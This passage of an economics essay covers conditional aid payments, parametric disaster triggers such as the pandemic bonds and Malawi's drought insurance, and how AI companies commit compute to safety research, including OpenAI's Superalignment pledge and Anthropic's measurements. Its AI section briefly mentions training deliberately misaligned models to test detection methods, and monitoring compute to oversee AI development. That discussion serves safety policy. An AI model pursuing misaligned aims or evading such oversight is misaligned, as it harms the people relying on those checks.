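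In August, the Council approved slightly more, just over €3.2 billion (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukraine Facility's fourth tranche amounts to EUR 3.2 bln*, 2025). Ukraine had missed 19% of the steps and received about 29% less money, so some steps were evidently worth more than others.

A source told RBC-Ukraine that the EU might pay the remaining money by the end of the year if Ukraine completed the reforms. The fifth payment, of more than €1.8 billion, covered nine new steps and one left over from the fourth, according to *Ukraine Facility*, from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Paying for reforms completed late preserves the incentive to finish them after a missed deadline. It also weakens the incentive to meet the deadline, though even a few months' delay in payment matters to a government at war.

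Ukraine still needed money after missing the three reforms, because the war continued and the payments mainly help to keep its public finances stable and its administration running. In 2026, the EU responded to that need by adding €8.3 billion to the facility for that year, according to the EEAS's *Council amends Ukraine Plan*. It attached new reform steps to the increase, so it did not separate need from performance entirely, but it raised the total through a separate decision and continued to assess performance in the quarterly reviews. At Argentina's first review, the IMF dealt with missed targets and a larger loan together, which made it harder to tell whether it was responding to need or excusing failure.

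### Aid that governments can't plan on

A finance minister who depends on conditional payments has to write a budget before knowing which will arrive. *Aid Volatility* (Bulíř and Hamann, 2003) compared aid with domestic revenue in 72 countries from 1975 to 1997. With both measured as shares of national income, the variance of aid around its trend was on average almost four times that of revenue. Aid also tended very slightly to fall when revenue fell.

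Hudson and Mosley (2007), in *Aid Volatility, Policy and Development*, agreed that aid was more volatile than revenue and that the gap was growing. But they showed that the finding that the gap was largest in the countries most dependent on aid came from how it was measured, and disappeared once they adjusted for the size of each country's aid.

Some volatility in aid is desirable. Hudson and Mosley found that food and emergency aid varied more than most other kinds, as they should if they respond to need. Aid can also vary widely and still be predictable if a donor announces well ahead that it will pay a lot one year and little the next. A government's budget suffers most when money it was counting on doesn't arrive on time.

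Bulíř and Hamann (2007), in *Volatility of Development Aid*, found that from 2000 to 2003, official lenders paid out about a third less in long-term loans than they had committed. Over the longer period from 1975, the poorest countries received about half of what lenders had committed to them.

Failed conditions explain only part of the gap. For their earlier paper, Bulíř and Hamann surveyed IMF economists responsible for 37 countries, mostly about 1998. Aid for particular projects came to 95% of IMF projections. Programme aid, which supports the budget as a whole and usually depends on an IMF programme staying on track, came to only 69%. Countries whose IMF programmes had been interrupted received 31% of the programme aid projected, though there were only a handful of them. Those whose programmes had stayed on track still received only 76%. Some of these governments may have broken a donor's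 own conditions, and some donors may simply have been late.

*Managing Aid Surprises* (Celasun and Walliser, 2008) examines how governments respond when they receive more or less aid than projected. In 13 countries with long-running IMF programmes, budget aid from 1992 to 2005 differed from projections by about 1% of national income, or 30% of the aid itself. It fell short in about 60% of years and exceeded projections in the rest.

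These surprises do harm even if they cancel out over time. When aid fell short by 1% of national income, governments cut investment by 0.1% to 0.2%. When an extra 1% arrived, they raised day-to-day spending by 0.6% but did not raise investment. The extra money usually came too late in the year to start building anything. A shortfall one year and an equal windfall the next would therefore leave a country with fewer roads and a larger wage bill than if the aid had arrived on schedule.

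The damage also depends on whether the government can borrow. West African countries in a currency union, which could hardly borrow from their central bank, cut investment by half of the aid shortfall, while the other countries cut it by only a sixth. Withholding a payment therefore does much more harm to a government with no savings and no credit than to one that can borrow.

Celasun and Walliser suggest deciding on payments early in the budget year and relying less on any single condition. Donors could also promise aid for up to ten years, tie the amount to indicators that change slowly, and keep the right to cut it quickly if a government's policies collapse. This would make aid more predictable, but donors would be slower to reward a government that had just started to reform. All these figures are about two decades old or more. The first remedy was already spreading among donors when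 Celasun and Walliser wrote.

### Why donors pay anyway

Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, examined about 200 programmes that offered loans in return for economic reforms. There was no correlation between the share of the promised money that donors paid out while the reforms were due and whether the government carried them out. Unpredictable aid might at least lead to reform if donors always enforced their conditions.

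This seems to conflict with the survey in which interrupted programmes received so much less. Both findings can be true if donors overlook most broken promises but stop paying together once the IMF formally suspends a programme. Hudson and Mosley also found that volatile programme aid was associated with broken conditions, but noted that donors don't always stop paying, partly because some recipients have bargaining power.

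Svensson's explanation is that a parliament or head office first decides how much aid each country will get, and officials later decide whether to release it. By then, the officials usually can't use the money for anything else. If withholding €50 million means it goes unspent, even a project of little value looks better than nothing, so they pay.

In the staging example, a funder that judged the second payment this way would spend the 80 on almost anything with some value, even if the pilot's results were poor, so it would pay for a review and then ignore it. The Samaritan's dilemma adds to the pressure to spend.

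Agencies also have their own reasons to spend. In his later paper, Svensson cites research at Sida, Sweden's aid agency, which found that many country departments made as much as 40% of their payments in the last two months of the budget year. Only 2% of the staff interviewed said promotions depended on how well their past projects had performed. Holding money back may shrink an official's budget for the next year, and an official who pays for a failed reform will probably have moved to another job before anybody evaluates it.

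### Making recipients compete

Svensson's remedy is for the donor to commit a larger sum to a group of countries, instead of a fixed amount to each, and divide it later according to how well each had performed compared with the others.

Suppose a donor has €100 million for two countries, only one of which reforms. Each euro does €1.50 of good in the country that reforms and 50 cents in the one that doesn't. If each country has its own €50 million, the donor does €25 million of good by paying the one that didn't reform and none by withholding the money. If the money is in a common pool, the donor can move that €50 million to the country that reformed, where it does €75 million of good. The donor then wants to enforce its condition, and both governments know this.

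The threat weakens if the successful country can't use more money well. If each extra euro there did less than 50 cents of good, the donor would go back to paying both countries.

Comparing countries also helps separate performance from luck. If a fall in coffee prices cuts both countries' revenue by 10%, both will miss a fixed revenue target, but their ranking won't change. The donor can then reward the government that coped better without working out how much damage the fall did.

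One objection is that competition makes aid even harder to plan on, since each country's payment depends on its neighbours. Svensson replies that if the countries face similar shocks, comparing them should reduce uncertainty. The donor can also make countries compete for only part of the money. If 80% were guaranteed and 20% open to competition, the arrangement would resemble fixed and variable tranches, except that money one country failed to earn would go to another.

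Recipients might also agree not to compete, a risk Svensson thinks needs more research. Managers at aid agencies may resist the scheme too, because they would lose control of their country budgets and have to make harder choices. In *The Political Economy of Multilateral Aid Funds*, Dreher, Simon and Valasek propose a related scheme in which several donor countries pool their aid and bargain over how to divide it only after recipients have acted. In their model, bargaining moves the money towards where it does the most good overall, so recipients compete for it by investing in better government beforehand.

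With a common pool, the donor still allocates money by performance, which may not reflect need. If an earthquake strikes only one of the countries, that country's results will fall behind the others' and it will get less money just when it needs more. The donor would have to correct the ranking for the earthquake or pay for disasters from a separate fund.

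## Money released automatically by a trigger

A donor that sets up a separate fund for disasters still has to decide which disasters qualify. It can judge each one as it happens, as with most escape clauses, or it can set a trigger in advance, such as a river rising above 20 metres.

A trigger's main attraction is speed, since no committee has to meet. The donor and the recipient also have nothing to negotiate once the disaster begins, and the recipient can't gain by exaggerating its losses, because the payment depends on the measurement. That last advantage disappears if the recipient can influence the measurement, as a government could if the payment depended on its own count of deaths from disease rather than on rainfall.

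A trigger may ease the Samaritan's dilemma. The town in the earlier example expected the government to pay 80% of any damage, so it didn't build its €2 million flood wall. If the government instead promised €40 million whenever the river passed a certain height, regardless of the damage, the town would get the money with or without a wall. The wall would then save the town the full expected loss of €5 million, so it would build it. But the government would sometimes pay €40 million to a town that had stayed dry.

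### Missed need and false alarms

A trigger can miss a real need or raise a false alarm by paying when there is no need. Both errors come from basis risk, the chance that the measurement won't match the real loss. The mismatch may come from poor data, a poor model or a poor fit between the model and local conditions, according to e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), which consultants wrote for the British government.

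Suppose one year in ten is bad, and a trigger pays in 70% of bad years and 5% of good ones. Over 1,000 years, it would pay in 70 of the 100 bad years, leaving people with nothing in the other 30, and would pay by mistake in 45 of the 900 good years. It would pay in 11.5% of all years, and only about 61% of its payments (70 out of 115) would be justified. False alarms make up so many of the payments because good years are nine times as common as bad ones.

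The donor could loosen the trigger so that it caught 90% of bad years but also paid in 15% of good ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on the costs of the two errors. If each missing euro does a net harm of 3, as for the relief agency, the expected yearly losses per euro of promised payment are:

| Trigger | If an unneeded euro is wasted | If it still does half a euro of good |
|---|---|---|
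| None | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| Strict (70% and 5%) | 13.5 cents | 11.3 cents |
| Loose (90% and 15%) | 16.5 cents | 9.8 cents |

The strict trigger is better if unneeded money is wasted, and the loose one is better if the money still does some good.

The donor could also appoint a panel that always judged correctly but took months to decide. A euro that arrives on time in a bad year prevents 4 euros of harm (the net harm of 3 euros plus the euro itself). If the delay destroyed half of that benefit, the panel would lose an average of 20 cents a year, more than either trigger. Assuming unneeded money is wasted, the panel does better than the strict trigger only if its delay destroys less than about a third of the benefit.

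### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after donors had been slow to pay for the fight against Ebola in West Africa. From July 2017, the facility had up to $425 million of insurance for the world's poorest countries, mostly through bonds. Investors earned interest on the bonds but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met the trigger.

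Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. The facility's insurance would pay $45 million once 250 people had died, provided that at least 20 of the deaths were in a second country, according to Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *The devil's in the detail*. By July 2019, about 1,700 people had died in Congo but only a few in neighbouring Uganda, so the insurance paid nothing. The facility also had a cash window, from which a steering body could pay at its discretion and which provided $61.4 million for two Congolese outbreaks, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020).

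The facility was supposed to stop outbreaks from becoming pandemics, but under the second-country rule its money arrived after the disease had spread, which was too late for that. In the 2014 epidemic, the estimated cost of an effective response rose from $5 million in the first month to $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. One defense of the rule is that the donors had also bought insurance against outbreaks that cross borders.

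For COVID-19, the trigger required 250 deaths, at least 20 deaths in each of two countries, exponential growth in cases, and a twelve-week wait from the start of the outbreak. China reported the outbreak on 31 December 2019. In mid-April, the firm that calculated the trigger confirmed that the outbreak had met every condition. On 27 April, the steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, about $3 million each. The waiting period in the contract accounted for twelve of the seventeen weeks between China's report and that decision. The last of the money reached the countries by the end of September.

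The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the insurance paid out, so the money came fairly early for them. That is a reasonable defence, though countries that test little also report few cases.

Donors got back more than the $107.2 million they had paid in premiums, but one pandemic in three years is a poor test of value. The campaign group Global Health Advocates, which Tacheva and colleagues cite, put the yearly cost of the insurance at $39 million and the expected payments at $20 million. The World Bank let the insurance lapse in July 2020 and closed the facility in April 2021.

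### Malawi's missing drought

African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, has an insurance company that covers governments against drought. Its model uses satellite rainfall data to estimate whether a typical crop got enough water, and from that, how many people will need help.

Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million for a 2015/16 policy that would pay out up to $30 million if the modelled number of affected people exceeded 1.39 million. These figures come from *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), written for ActionAid, a charity that opposed the scheme. At that price, Malawi would need to receive the full payment about one year in six to recover its premiums.

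The rains came late, and halfway through the season the model's estimate was 4 million people. After several weeks of heavy rain, the estimate dropped to 20,594. Malawian officials could see ruined crops and refused to sign the end-of-season report. In May 2016, the government and aid agencies estimated that 6.5 million people needed food.

African Risk Capacity (2016) concluded that the model had worked as designed but was based on a maize variety that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, while farmers had switched to one that takes about 90. With the new variety, the estimate rose to about 2 million people. The insurer issued an amended policy and agreed in November to pay $8.1 million. Malawi received the money in January 2017, nine months after declaring an emergency (Climate Home News, *G7-backed insurance 'too little, too late' for Malawi drought, report finds*). The payout covered about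 2% of the response's expected cost of $395 million.

The maize variety may not be the whole explanation. According to e-Pact, researchers hired by the insurer found that the drought seemed to have hurt both varieties equally, and that unusual heat, which the model left out, had damaged crops. If heat was the main cause, correcting the model's assumption about maize produced a better answer for 2016 without fixing the model.

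Malawi did not renew the policy the next year, and neither did Kenya, where some officials also thought the model should have triggered a payout. Malawi later took out four regional policies, so that good rain in one region could not offset a drought in another. An earlier drought contract had never paid because it used a national average. The regional policies were due to pay over $14.2 million in June 2022, according to The Royal Gazette's *Malawi benefits from payout for African risks* (2022).

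In August 2024, Malawi received another $11.2 million, meant for more than 350,000 households, according to ReliefWeb's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group issue $11.2 million*. That is about $32 per household. The insurance also pays only at the end of the season, according to the EU website Capacity4dev, which describes more recent work with Malawi and Zambia on acting earlier. A payment at harvest can buy food but comes too late for a farmer deciding whether to replant.

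### Credit that opens when a government declares an emergency

A government can also arrange a loan before a disaster and draw on it afterwards. The World Bank calls its version a catastrophe deferred drawdown option. The money usually becomes available when the country declares a state of emergency, according to the bank's *IBRD Development Policy Loan with Catastrophe Deferred Drawdown Option (Cat DDO)* (2024). For approval, the country needs sound economic policies and a satisfactory programme for managing disaster risk, and the bank checks both from time to time.

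The Philippines had one such credit line from September 2011 to October 2014. The World Bank approved a second, for $500 million, in December 2015, according to BusinessMirror's *World Bank's Disaster Risk Management Development Policy Loan* (2018).

Some World Bank loans are released when the borrowing government declares an emergency. *Disaster Risk Financing* (2016), by the V20 group of countries vulnerable to climate change, calls this a soft trigger. Basis risk is low because the government can look at the actual damage before it declares an emergency. But the borrower controls the trigger, so a government with a spending bias could declare one too readily. The main restraint is that it has to repay the money. If the World Bank gave the same sum as a grant on the same terms, governments would have far more reason to declare emergencies.

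Lenders can also limit the size of the loan. The Inter-American Development Bank caps its version at $1 billion or 1% of national income, whichever is less. It may increase the loan by up to 100% once the country has drawn all of it, according to its *Deferred Drawdown Option for Catastrophic Risks*. This partly protects a country whose disaster is worse than expected, but a government that counts on the increase may not treat the first limit as binding.

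Credit and insurance suit different disasters. A country can repay a loan after a moderate flood, but a catastrophe may leave it unable to borrow safely. Insurance is expensive for frequent disasters because the premium must cover frequent payments. The World Bank's *Disaster Risk Transfer* (2024) recommends combining credit and insurance in layers. By September 2024, the bank had arranged 55 insurance-type deals worth about $6.5 billion in cover.

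### Ebola in 2026

The World Bank also hosts the Pandemic Fund, whose board decides whether to release money after the World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency. The fund's *Emergency Financing Procedures* (2025) require the board to meet within three weeks of the declaration and state explicitly that release is not automatic.

The first big test came in 2026, when a form of Ebola with no vaccine or treatment spread in Central and Eastern Africa. The WHO declared an emergency on 17 May, and by 29 May the Pandemic Fund's board had approved up to $220.6 million, according to its *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026). By 20 May, the outbreak had caused 139 deaths among suspected cases, according to the EU's disease control agency, ECDC (2026), fewer than the 250 deaths the old bonds required before paying out.

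A board that has rules and a deadline can therefore act faster than a badly designed trigger. But the fund had already granted $175.7 million of the $220.6 million to projects in the region, and countries could now ask to redirect it. The other $44.9 million came from approving planned projects sooner. Under the procedures, redirecting money on a large scale can take another five weeks, and it leaves less for the laboratories and training the money was meant to pay for.

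### Cash before the flood

In July 2020, the UN tried paying people in Bangladesh before a flood disaster. On 4 July, a forecast of extreme flooding on the Jamuna River set off preparations, and staff began phoning poor households to check their details. On 11 July, a five-day forecast put the river 0.85 metres above the official danger level, which released the money. The World Food Programme sent about $53 each to 23,434 households, roughly $1.2 million in total, mainly from the UN's emergency fund. More than half of the households received the money on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak. After the 2019 flood, similar payments had arrived 100 days after the peak.

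Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early*, surveyed 6,803 of the households chosen for payment and 2,235 that were not, all from the same aid lists. The second group was not chosen because the UN had time to hire only one mobile payment company, bKash, and these households had no working bKash account, though nearly all had access to some digital wallet.

Ten to twelve weeks later, children in about 84% of paid households and 80% of unpaid households had eaten three meals the previous day. Paid households were also more likely to have moved their livestock to safety (21% against 17%), and they lost fewer animals and crops. In a smaller survey after five months, 29% of unpaid households recalled going a whole day without food during the flood, and paid households were 62% less likely to have done so. By then, unpaid households had caught up on children's meals and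 life satisfaction, but adults in paid households were eating better.

Households without a working account were slightly less educated and may also have differed in ways the survey missed. The reduction in hunger is large, but the finding relies on respondents' memory. An earlier version of the study, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), reported a 36% reduction.

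A bigger limitation is that the study compared early cash with no cash, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from paying early. The 2021 version reported that earlier payments did more good. In the 2026 version, the effect of each extra day disappeared after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The payment may also have worked partly as a warning, since only 60% of unpaid households recalled getting a warning. If so, a text message could have had some of the same effect for much less than $53.

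The case for paying early is still strong here, because the river forecasts were very accurate and a false alarm would have cost little. Most of the money went on food, which poor families need in a dry year too. This favours a fairly loose trigger, as in the second column of the table.

### Who sets the measure and who can change it

Investors in the pandemic bonds stood to profit if the trigger missed an outbreak, whereas in Bangladesh the UN held the money and nobody stood to profit from a missed flood. The World Bank reports that it chose the bonds' payout conditions in close coordination with the WHO, using past outbreaks. The campaign group Debt Justice counters in *Speculators make 13% despite Ebola crisis in DR Congo* that the definition of a pandemic came out of contract negotiations with the private sector. These accounts can both be true. GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings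 don't invalidate ILS yet* recounts that Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, wrote that making the bonds attractive meant making a payout less likely. The flaw was that the bonds made payouts rare by excluding the early weeks, when money does the most good. Rare payouts aren't a flaw in themselves, since they should lower the premium.

Malawi got its money only because the insurer was willing to amend the policy after the drought. Amending it was fairer to Malawi than enforcing a mistake, but it brings back the bargaining that a trigger is supposed to prevent. Any government that receives no payout now has a reason to ask for a new calculation, and no government will ask for one after a payout it didn't need.

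A separate fund that pays at its managers' discretion, like the pandemic facility's cash window, can cover needs the trigger misses without reopening the contract. In the earlier example, suppose a panel could make late payments in the bad years that the strict trigger missed. If the delay halved the benefit, the expected loss would fall from 13.5 cents to 10.5, before the cost of the panel. The trigger would still pay quickly in most bad years.

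The best time to correct a model is before the season, when neither side knows whom an error will favour. e-Pact found that African Risk Capacity compared its model's results with conditions on the ground only after deciding whether to pay. A survey of what farmers had planted could have caught the maize error months earlier.

A trigger's errors take too long to show up in its record. Twenty years of data would include about two bad years, and a trigger that catches only 70% of bad years would catch both about half the time and look perfect.

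## Computing power promised to AI safety research

An AI company can commit computing power, known in the industry as compute, as well as money. Compute comes from large numbers of specialised chips that train AI models, run them for users and test new ideas. AI safety researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend and to find out when they don't. In July 2023, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, promised part of its compute to this research, and people still disagree about how much it promised.

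### What safety researchers use compute for

Safety researchers need compute to test their ideas on working models. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so neither input produces progress without the other. If the same formula held for safety research, which is only a guess, a team that got a tenth of the compute it had planned on would make about 35% as much progress with the same staff.

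OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes some of the work. Researchers would train AI systems to help people judge the output of other AI systems, and automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside a model. They would also train some models to be misaligned, or to pursue the wrong aims, to check that their methods could detect it. The goal was to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human, which could then use far more compute to do the rest of the work.

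AI systems have since begun to do safety research. In April 2026, Anthropic, a rival company, published a demonstration in which nine AI agents ran a safety research project from start to finish. They worked for over 800 hours in total, used about $18,000 of compute and closed 97% of the performance gap that the project targeted, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. The agents cost roughly $22 an hour each, so a safety team that works this way can use much more compute without hiring anyone.

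While a chip runs a safety experiment, it can't train the next model or serve customers. Training leads to new products, and customers pay for what they use, but a safety experiment may never earn anything. In the newsvendor rule, the surplus cost of safety compute is the value of whatever else the chips would have done. A company can't save idle chip time for later, but it can usually lend idle chips to another team quickly. A generous allocation for safety therefore costs little if the company can take back what the researchers don't use.

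### What OpenAI promised

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

The words "to date" make this a fixed amount, however many chips OpenAI later acquired. People often left those words out. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike himself as writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount", which makes the pledge sound like a fifth of whatever compute the company has.

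OpenAI didn't publish a schedule or define "secured", which could mean only the chips it was already using or also those it had ordered. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that even the team was never told how to calculate the amount. According to one of his sources, the promise could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

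It was also unclear who would get the compute. In the announcement's opening paragraph, OpenAI introduces the new team and then promises the compute "to this effort", which sounds like a promise to the team. Further down, it calls the team its main bet but expects many teams to contribute. In the summer of 2024, it told a group of US senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and that OpenAI was still upholding it.

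The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI on the number of teams. But in its reply to the senators, the company also widened the purpose from the alignment of superintelligent systems to AI safety in general. The announcement had described work on the safety of current models as separate. Under the wider purpose, OpenAI could count the compute it would have to spend anyway on checking the next ChatGPT for misuse.

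### How a fixed amount shrinks as a share

A safety share is the fraction of a stated total of compute that goes to safety research. If the total grows and the amount for safety doesn't, the share falls. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's chips could do 100 units of computing a year in July 2023, and that its compute tripled every year after that. The table shows how many units safety research would get each year under each schedule, and what share of that year's total they would be.

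| Year | Total compute | 5 units a year | 20 units a year | Most in year four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 2 (2%) |
| 2 | 300 | 5 (1.7%) | 20 (6.7%) | 2 (0.7%) |
| 3 | 900 | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (2.2%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 14 (0.5%) |
| All four | 4,000 | 20 (0.5%) | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) |

If the pledge meant a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would have over the four years, it amounted to 800 units, 40 times as much as under the smallest reading.

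The tripling is an assumption, and the safety share would shrink more slowly if compute grew more slowly. If compute only doubled each year, a share of 5% would fall to 0.6% by the fourth year, and if it grew by half each year, to 1.5%. But OpenAI's compute has certainly grown fast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that at the end of 2025 the company was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, a larger share than a year earlier. Compute growth of 50% to 100% a year could halve a safety share in a year or two, whereas inflation took almost three decades to halve the value of the US block grant for welfare.

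Unlike the welfare grant, the five units still provide as much as before, enough to run the same number of experiments of the same size. Whether the falling share does harm depends on which models the researchers have to study. If they can learn what they need from small models, five units are as useful in the fourth year as in the first. If they have to use the company's newest model, and the computing power needed for each experiment rises in line with the company's total, they can run only one experiment in the fourth year for every 27 in the first.

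Growth in its compute also gives the company a reason to delay. Fourteen units would be 14% of its compute in the first year but only about 0.5% in the fourth. Some delay is sensible, because a new team may not be able to use a fifth of a large company's chips right away. But this team was supposed to solve the problem within the same four years, so compute that arrived near the end would have been too late for most of its experiments.

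### What the team received

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike left. The company moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other teams. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI gave the team a regular compute budget and reassessed it every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips ("flex" compute) between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The team published one set of experiments, in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

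The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. All spoke anonymously, and some may have been disappointed members of the team, but Leike's public complaint supports their claim that the team lacked compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

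A 2026 New Yorker investigation put the team's share of compute at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. If that means a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the team was getting a fifth to two-fifths of what even the 5%-a-year reading would have given it. If it means a share of OpenAI's total at the time, the shortfall was smaller, because the total was growing.

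After Leike's resignation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted to emphasize testing models under development over theoretical approaches to future ones. That could be a good reason for moving compute from one kind of safety research to another, but not for counting the old promise as kept.

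Altman has also defended changing course in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that he told the New Yorker some people want a leader who will stick to a view whatever happens, but AI is a field where "things change extremely quickly". He has a point, since a company that learns its safety researchers need fewer chips shouldn't leave the extra ones idle. But OpenAI's announcement contained no procedure for changing the amount of computing power it promised.

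### A floor on paper and a ceiling in practice

OpenAI told the senators that its pledge was for "at least" 20%, which makes it a floor. The team's quarterly budget was a ceiling. It was adjustable in principle, because the team could ask for flex compute, but the refusals made it nearly fixed within each quarter. The floor should have kept the budget from being set too low, but it didn't, because nobody had said how much compute was due in any one quarter.

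According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI refused the team's requests for more chips while the team was still far below the promised 20%. Refusing such requests isn't always wrong, since researchers who don't pay for compute may ask for too much. But a guaranteed minimum is supposed to spare the recipient from having to argue for each unit below it. The sources said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence in the company to win those arguments.

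OpenAI could have given the team an account like the one Malenko recommends for division managers, credited it with a stated number of chip-hours, and let the team use them without asking permission. The balance would have shown how much of the promised computing power remained, and OpenAI would have had to admit it if it wanted to provide computing power late.

The pledge sets a minimum, but it guarantees very little if OpenAI alone can interpret it. It is currently almost impossible to break before it expires. If OpenAI can choose the schedule, it can wait until July 2027 to deliver most of the compute. If it can choose what counts as safety work, outsiders won't be able to check the total even then.

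### What Anthropic has measured

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it uses its compute. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown in development. Anthropic argued that compute could help enforce such an agreement because it is among the easiest inputs to AI research to verify (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

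Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Safety work included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Within the research that AI systems led, safety's share of compute was about 12%.

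The 6% is a share of Anthropic's compute for research and development, which excludes the chips that serve customers. If those chips made up half of Anthropic's compute, the 6% would be 3% of the total. The 6% also can't be compared with the New Yorker's 1% to 2%, because that range covers one team at another company, while Anthropic's figure covers all its safety work.

One week is a short sample for a company whose largest training runs can use a great many chips. Suppose safety work uses 6 units out of 100, and a training run that uses 40 then ends. If the company gives those chips to customers, the total falls to 60 and the safety share rises to 10%, even though the safety researchers have no more chips than before. Large training runs may also explain part of the gap between 6% and 12%, if humans lead most of them.

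Anthropic calls its estimates conservative. The company counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If such work had used another 4% of the compute, for example, counting it as safety work would have raised safety's share from 6% to 10%.

An inspector can count chips fairly easily, but telling what they are used for is much harder. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, may make it both safer and easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary between safety and capability work is too fuzzy to define perfectly. They want to limit the compute used to improve AI capabilities, which would give companies a reason to relabel capability work as safety work,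 much as some fiscal rules give officials a reason to relabel ordinary spending as investment. Westover and Sheffield therefore prefer to count doubtful work as capability work, as Anthropic did.

Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It expects the numbers to change if companies agree to slow down. The 6% figure is a measurement and doesn't commit Anthropic to using as much next year. The September 2026 White House accord on AI does not appear to set an amount of compute for safety either, though some researchers have proposed minimum shares.

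### Whether it was enough

As with the US disaster fund, the amount used doesn't show how much was needed. The share would be 6% whether Anthropic's researchers had all the chips they could use that week or were waiting for more.

A low share of compute for safety can also be appropriate. Safety research usually needs less compute than training the most advanced models, and some of it depends more on human expertise, as Anthropic acknowledges in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Hiring 50 more safety researchers to study small models would hardly change a company's safety share, but it might do more good than doubling its safety compute.

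Kahn's report of refused requests is better evidence of a shortage than any of the percentages, but it shows only what researchers wanted when compute was free to them. A company could learn more by letting its safety team trade some of its compute for extra staff, or the reverse. If the team gave up compute to hire people, it probably had enough.

When OpenAI announced its 20% commitment, it didn't estimate how much compute the problem would take or explain why it had chosen that figure, so 20% wasn't a reliable measure of need. If the team got 1% or 2%, it got far less than most people thought OpenAI had promised, but how much the research needed is unknown. It might have needed 5% or 50%.

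## Fixed or rising shares of compute for AI safety

OpenAI promised a fixed amount of compute for safety, which becomes a smaller share as the company grows. Other proposals fix the share itself, or raise it as AI models become more capable. An economic model from November 2026 instead supports a share that starts high and then falls. Much of the disagreement is about when safety research does the most good.

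### What the proposals would fix

A constant share is the simplest rule. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. If research used 60% of a company's compute and safety got a third of that, safety would get 20% of the total. Anthropic's safety share, 6% of its research compute, would have to rise more than fivefold to reach a third.

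*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, proposes that the US government make AI companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. Together, these floors put a very tight ceiling of 5% on capability research, which makes models more powerful.

The safety floor would start at about 5%, low enough that companies could do little harm by misusing all of it, and rise to 25% once the publication rules worked. The government would then keep adjusting both floors as it measured the models' capabilities. The group wants strict limits in place by roughly the time AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. Its members' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

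In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) calls for safety to get 25% of compute by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more after that. ptd takes the 25% from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost. The 205 seems to be based on a rough guess that danger doubles every 5 points. ptd estimates that the worst AI attack so far, which happened when the best public model scored 169, did $3–6 billion in damage. At that rate, the damage at 205 would be $440–880 billion, close to the $700 billion that ptd gives for the Chernobyl disaster. ptd admits that the reasoning is crude and the share too low, but thinks that companies might agree to it and that it would set a precedent.

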